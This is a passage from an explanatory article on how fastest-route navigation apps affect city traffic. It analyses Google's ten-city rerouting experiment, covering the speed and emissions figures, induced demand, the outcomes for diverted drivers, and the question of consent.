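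Cities have tried to make such shortcuts less attractive. Fremont, in the San Francisco Bay Area, put up stop signs, built speed bumps and changed its traffic signals. In Cabannes's simplified model of the town, 80 per cent of commuters use the freeway and every commute has a travel cost of 24. Obstacles that add 5 to the cost of the shortcut raise the freeway's share only to 85 per cent, and every commute then costs 25. If all commuters stayed on the freeway, the shortcut would cost residents 9 without obstacles. A ban on through traffic would therefore suit residents much better than speed bumps, which slow them down too. Leonia, in New Jersey, restricted access for non-residents.

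### Why the simulations disagree

The Italian and Los Angeles models make different assumptions about drivers who don't use an app. In the Los Angeles model these drivers stay on the motorway, so an app can only divert drivers off it. In the Italian model they spread over many streets, so an app concentrates drivers on main roads. Real drivers probably include both kinds, such as visitors who follow the signs to the motorway and taxi drivers who know the back streets.

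The Salt Lake City figures are harder to compare with the others because they cover only the app's users, in light traffic and at an adoption rate that Google did not disclose. They are compatible with the Italian results, since an app can save its users time when few drivers use it but help the city as a whole less as more drivers adopt it.

In theory, a fastest-route service can either help or harm traffic. At best it brings traffic to the Wardrop equilibrium, where total travel time may be lower or higher than before. Cabannes gives two versions of Braess's network. As app use grows, every driver's travel time falls in one version and rises in the other.

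### Google's ten-city experiment

Route Fifty's *The Perfect Selfishness of Mapping Apps* (2018) reported Bayen's proposal that apps deliberately spread drivers over different routes. Bayen thought this would require competing companies to work together. Google later tried it without its competitors, with Bayen and Cabannes among its collaborators.

*The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes the experiment, whose results appeared in *Nature Cities*. In each of ten cities, Google selected about 100 road segments with a history of congestion. It then changed how Google Maps valued routes through those segments, so that the app favoured alternatives with similar travel times on similar types of road. For example, if the usual route takes 30 minutes and an alternative takes 30 and a half, adding one minute to the usual route's calculated time makes the app recommend the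 alternative.

The experiment lasted six months. Google alternated between the modified and ordinary algorithms from day to day, applying each to the whole city. It changed the recommended route for less than 2 per cent of the trips it observed.

Switching a whole city at once means that comparing treatment days with control days measures the benefit to all drivers. In an ordinary randomised trial, Google would have diverted half its users and compared them with the other half. Both halves would have benefited from the emptier roads, so the comparison would have missed most of the effect. Differences in weather and accidents between treatment and control days should largely even out over six months.

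Interia's *Mapy Google celowo kierowały na objazdy. Zaskakujący test w miastach*, from a Polish news site, adds figures for individual cities and for travel time:

| Measure | Change on treatment days |
|---|---|
| Speed on targeted segments, all cities | +2% |
| Speed on targeted segments, Los Angeles | +4.6% |
| Speed on targeted segments, Atlanta | +3.3% |
| Fuel consumption rate on targeted segments | −0.5 to −1.0% |
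| Speed on all affected segments | +0.35% |
| Speed on all affected segments, morning and afternoon peaks | +0.5% |
| Average trip time | −0.7% |

The affected segments include those that gained traffic, so the experiment did more than move congestion from one road to another. In Atlanta, for example, traffic moved from the central motorway to many roads around the edge of the city, and each gained only a little.

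A 2 per cent increase in speed is believable for such a small intervention. Under the Bureau of Public Roads function, removing 4 per cent of the vehicles from a road at capacity makes traffic on it 2 per cent faster. At one and a half times capacity, removing 1.2 per cent has the same effect. Google changed few trips but concentrated the changes on the roads where each vehicle causes the most delay.

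Sources differ on which trips the 0.7 per cent reduction in travel time covers. Interia gives it as the reduction in the average duration of whole trips, while Roepel (2026), in *The Reason Why Google Maps Sometimes Gives You A Bad Route*, applies it to cars in the congested areas. It can hardly describe every trip in a city, since speeds rose by only 0.35 per cent even on the affected roads. The figure probably describes trips that spend a little over a third of their time on targeted segments, since those would take 0.7 per cent less time.

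### The emissions estimate

Arora and Kreidieh estimate that the routing could save "thousands of tons" of carbon dioxide equivalent per city per year. Roepel, drawing on the San Francisco news site SFGate, gives about 1,000 tons per city but doesn't state the period. If that figure is annual, it is at or below the low end of Arora and Kreidieh's estimate. If it covers only the roughly 90 treatment days, it corresponds to about 4,000 tons a year, which is consistent with their estimate.

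Either amount is small for a large city. A typical American car emits four to five tons of carbon dioxide a year, so slightly more than 200 cars emit 1,000 tons in a year. The saving is also a projection. Google measured speeds on alternate days, estimated fuel use from those speeds and scaled the result up to a year, which assumes that the effect would last if the modified routing ran every day.

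### Effects that take longer than a day

That assumption is the weakest part of the case for network routing. A commuter who finds the motorway slightly faster on Tuesday has no reason to expect the same on Wednesday, when the ordinary algorithm is back. The experiment therefore measures the effect before private drivers have had time to change their habits.

If Google used the modified algorithm every day, private drivers could offset its effect on congestion. This is more likely because Google picked detours with travel times similar to those of the original routes, and private drivers often use both already. In San Francisco, according to Interia, it moved some drivers from US 101 to I-280, another motorway. On such a pair of roads, a service that diverts 2 per cent of trips would probably be far below the threshold at which its routing starts to affect congestion.

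However, drivers may not respond to such small differences. A 2 per cent increase in speed saves 12 seconds on a ten-minute stretch, which no commuter would notice. Competing apps might respond, since an app with live data can detect that a road has become faster and send its own users there within minutes. This may already have offset some of the gains on treatment days, in which case the measured gains are what remained.

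Faster roads can also attract trips that people would otherwise have made by train, at another time or not at all. Economists call this induced demand, and Bayen discussed it when SFGate reported on the experiment in September 2026. Unlike offsetting, it adds vehicles to the road network at that hour, so even an operator that controlled every vehicle on the road could not prevent it by routing alone. The experiment could not measure this either, because people do not give up a train pass for a motorway that is slightly faster every other day.

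Even moderate induced demand could remove the environmental benefit. Suppose, for illustration, that a 1 per cent reduction in travel time brings 0.5 per cent more traffic, and that rerouting has cut travel time by 2 per cent on a road carrying one and a half times its capacity. With the Bureau's function, new traffic cancels almost half of this gain, leaving the road about 1 per cent faster with 0.5 per cent more vehicles. If the fuel saving per vehicle shrinks in the same proportion, from between 0.5 and 1 per cent to between 0.25 and 0.5 per cent, total emissions on the road are the same as before the rerouting or slightly higher.

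Google could test for both effects by leaving the modified routing on for several months in some cities and not in others. If the gain shrank from month to month in the treated cities, private drivers or new trips would probably be the cause. The trial would need more than ten cities, because it would provide far fewer comparisons than alternating days does, and each city has its own roadworks and economic trends.

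### What happened to the diverted drivers

Arora and Kreidieh conclude that coordination can benefit all road users, including people who do not use the app, but they do not report separate travel times for the drivers Google diverted. Average speeds cannot show whether every driver benefited, because the average still improves if a hundred drivers each save 30 seconds and two others each lose two minutes.

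The best available evidence is the San Francisco example. Interia reports that drivers who stayed on US 101 saved tens of seconds, while the diverted drivers' travel times hardly increased. This is to be expected near an equilibrium. When the operator in the example with 7,000 drivers moves 150 vehicles to the long road, each of them loses only about 12 seconds, but so does each of the 3,376 drivers already there. Neither account gives travel times for the equivalent group in San Francisco, the drivers who were already using I-280.

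One example is also weak evidence about the other nine cities or the worst cases. A detour that is half a minute slower on average may be ten minutes slower on a day when a lorry breaks down on it. Google can check both by identifying the trips on control days that the modified algorithm would have diverted, then comparing their travel times with those of the trips it did divert on treatment days. The comparison should include how often diverted drivers arrived much later than the app had predicted, since a driver with a train to catch cares more about a long delay than about the average travel time.

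### Consent

Arora and Kreidieh do not mention telling drivers about the experiment or asking cities for permission. SFGate reported that Google had not said whether drivers or cities knew. In explaining why they used simulations, Cornacchia and colleagues write that large experiments on real roads would require drivers' explicit consent and city-level coordination.

There is a reasonable case for Google rerouting drivers without their consent. Companies adjust their routing algorithms all the time without asking. The detours were meant to take about as long as the usual routes, and, as Roepel points out, users could still choose another route. Asking would also have limited the experiment to volunteers, who may behave differently from other drivers.

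But the choice on the screen does not protect drivers much if they believe the app has recommended the best route for them. Most people use a navigation service because they can't compare the routes themselves. Residents of the roads that gained traffic had no choice at all, and a city that wanted to divert vehicles past their homes would normally have to answer to them. The restriction to similar types of road probably kept most detours out of residential streets, but people live beside main roads too.

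Telling drivers why they are being rerouted could also change the result. In the Enschede experiment, commuters who knew that a detour was meant to ease congestion refused it more than half the time. Those detours added far more time than Google intended to add, so its users might be more willing to accept them. But if many refused, fewer vehicles would leave the congested roads and speeds there would rise by less than 2 per cent.
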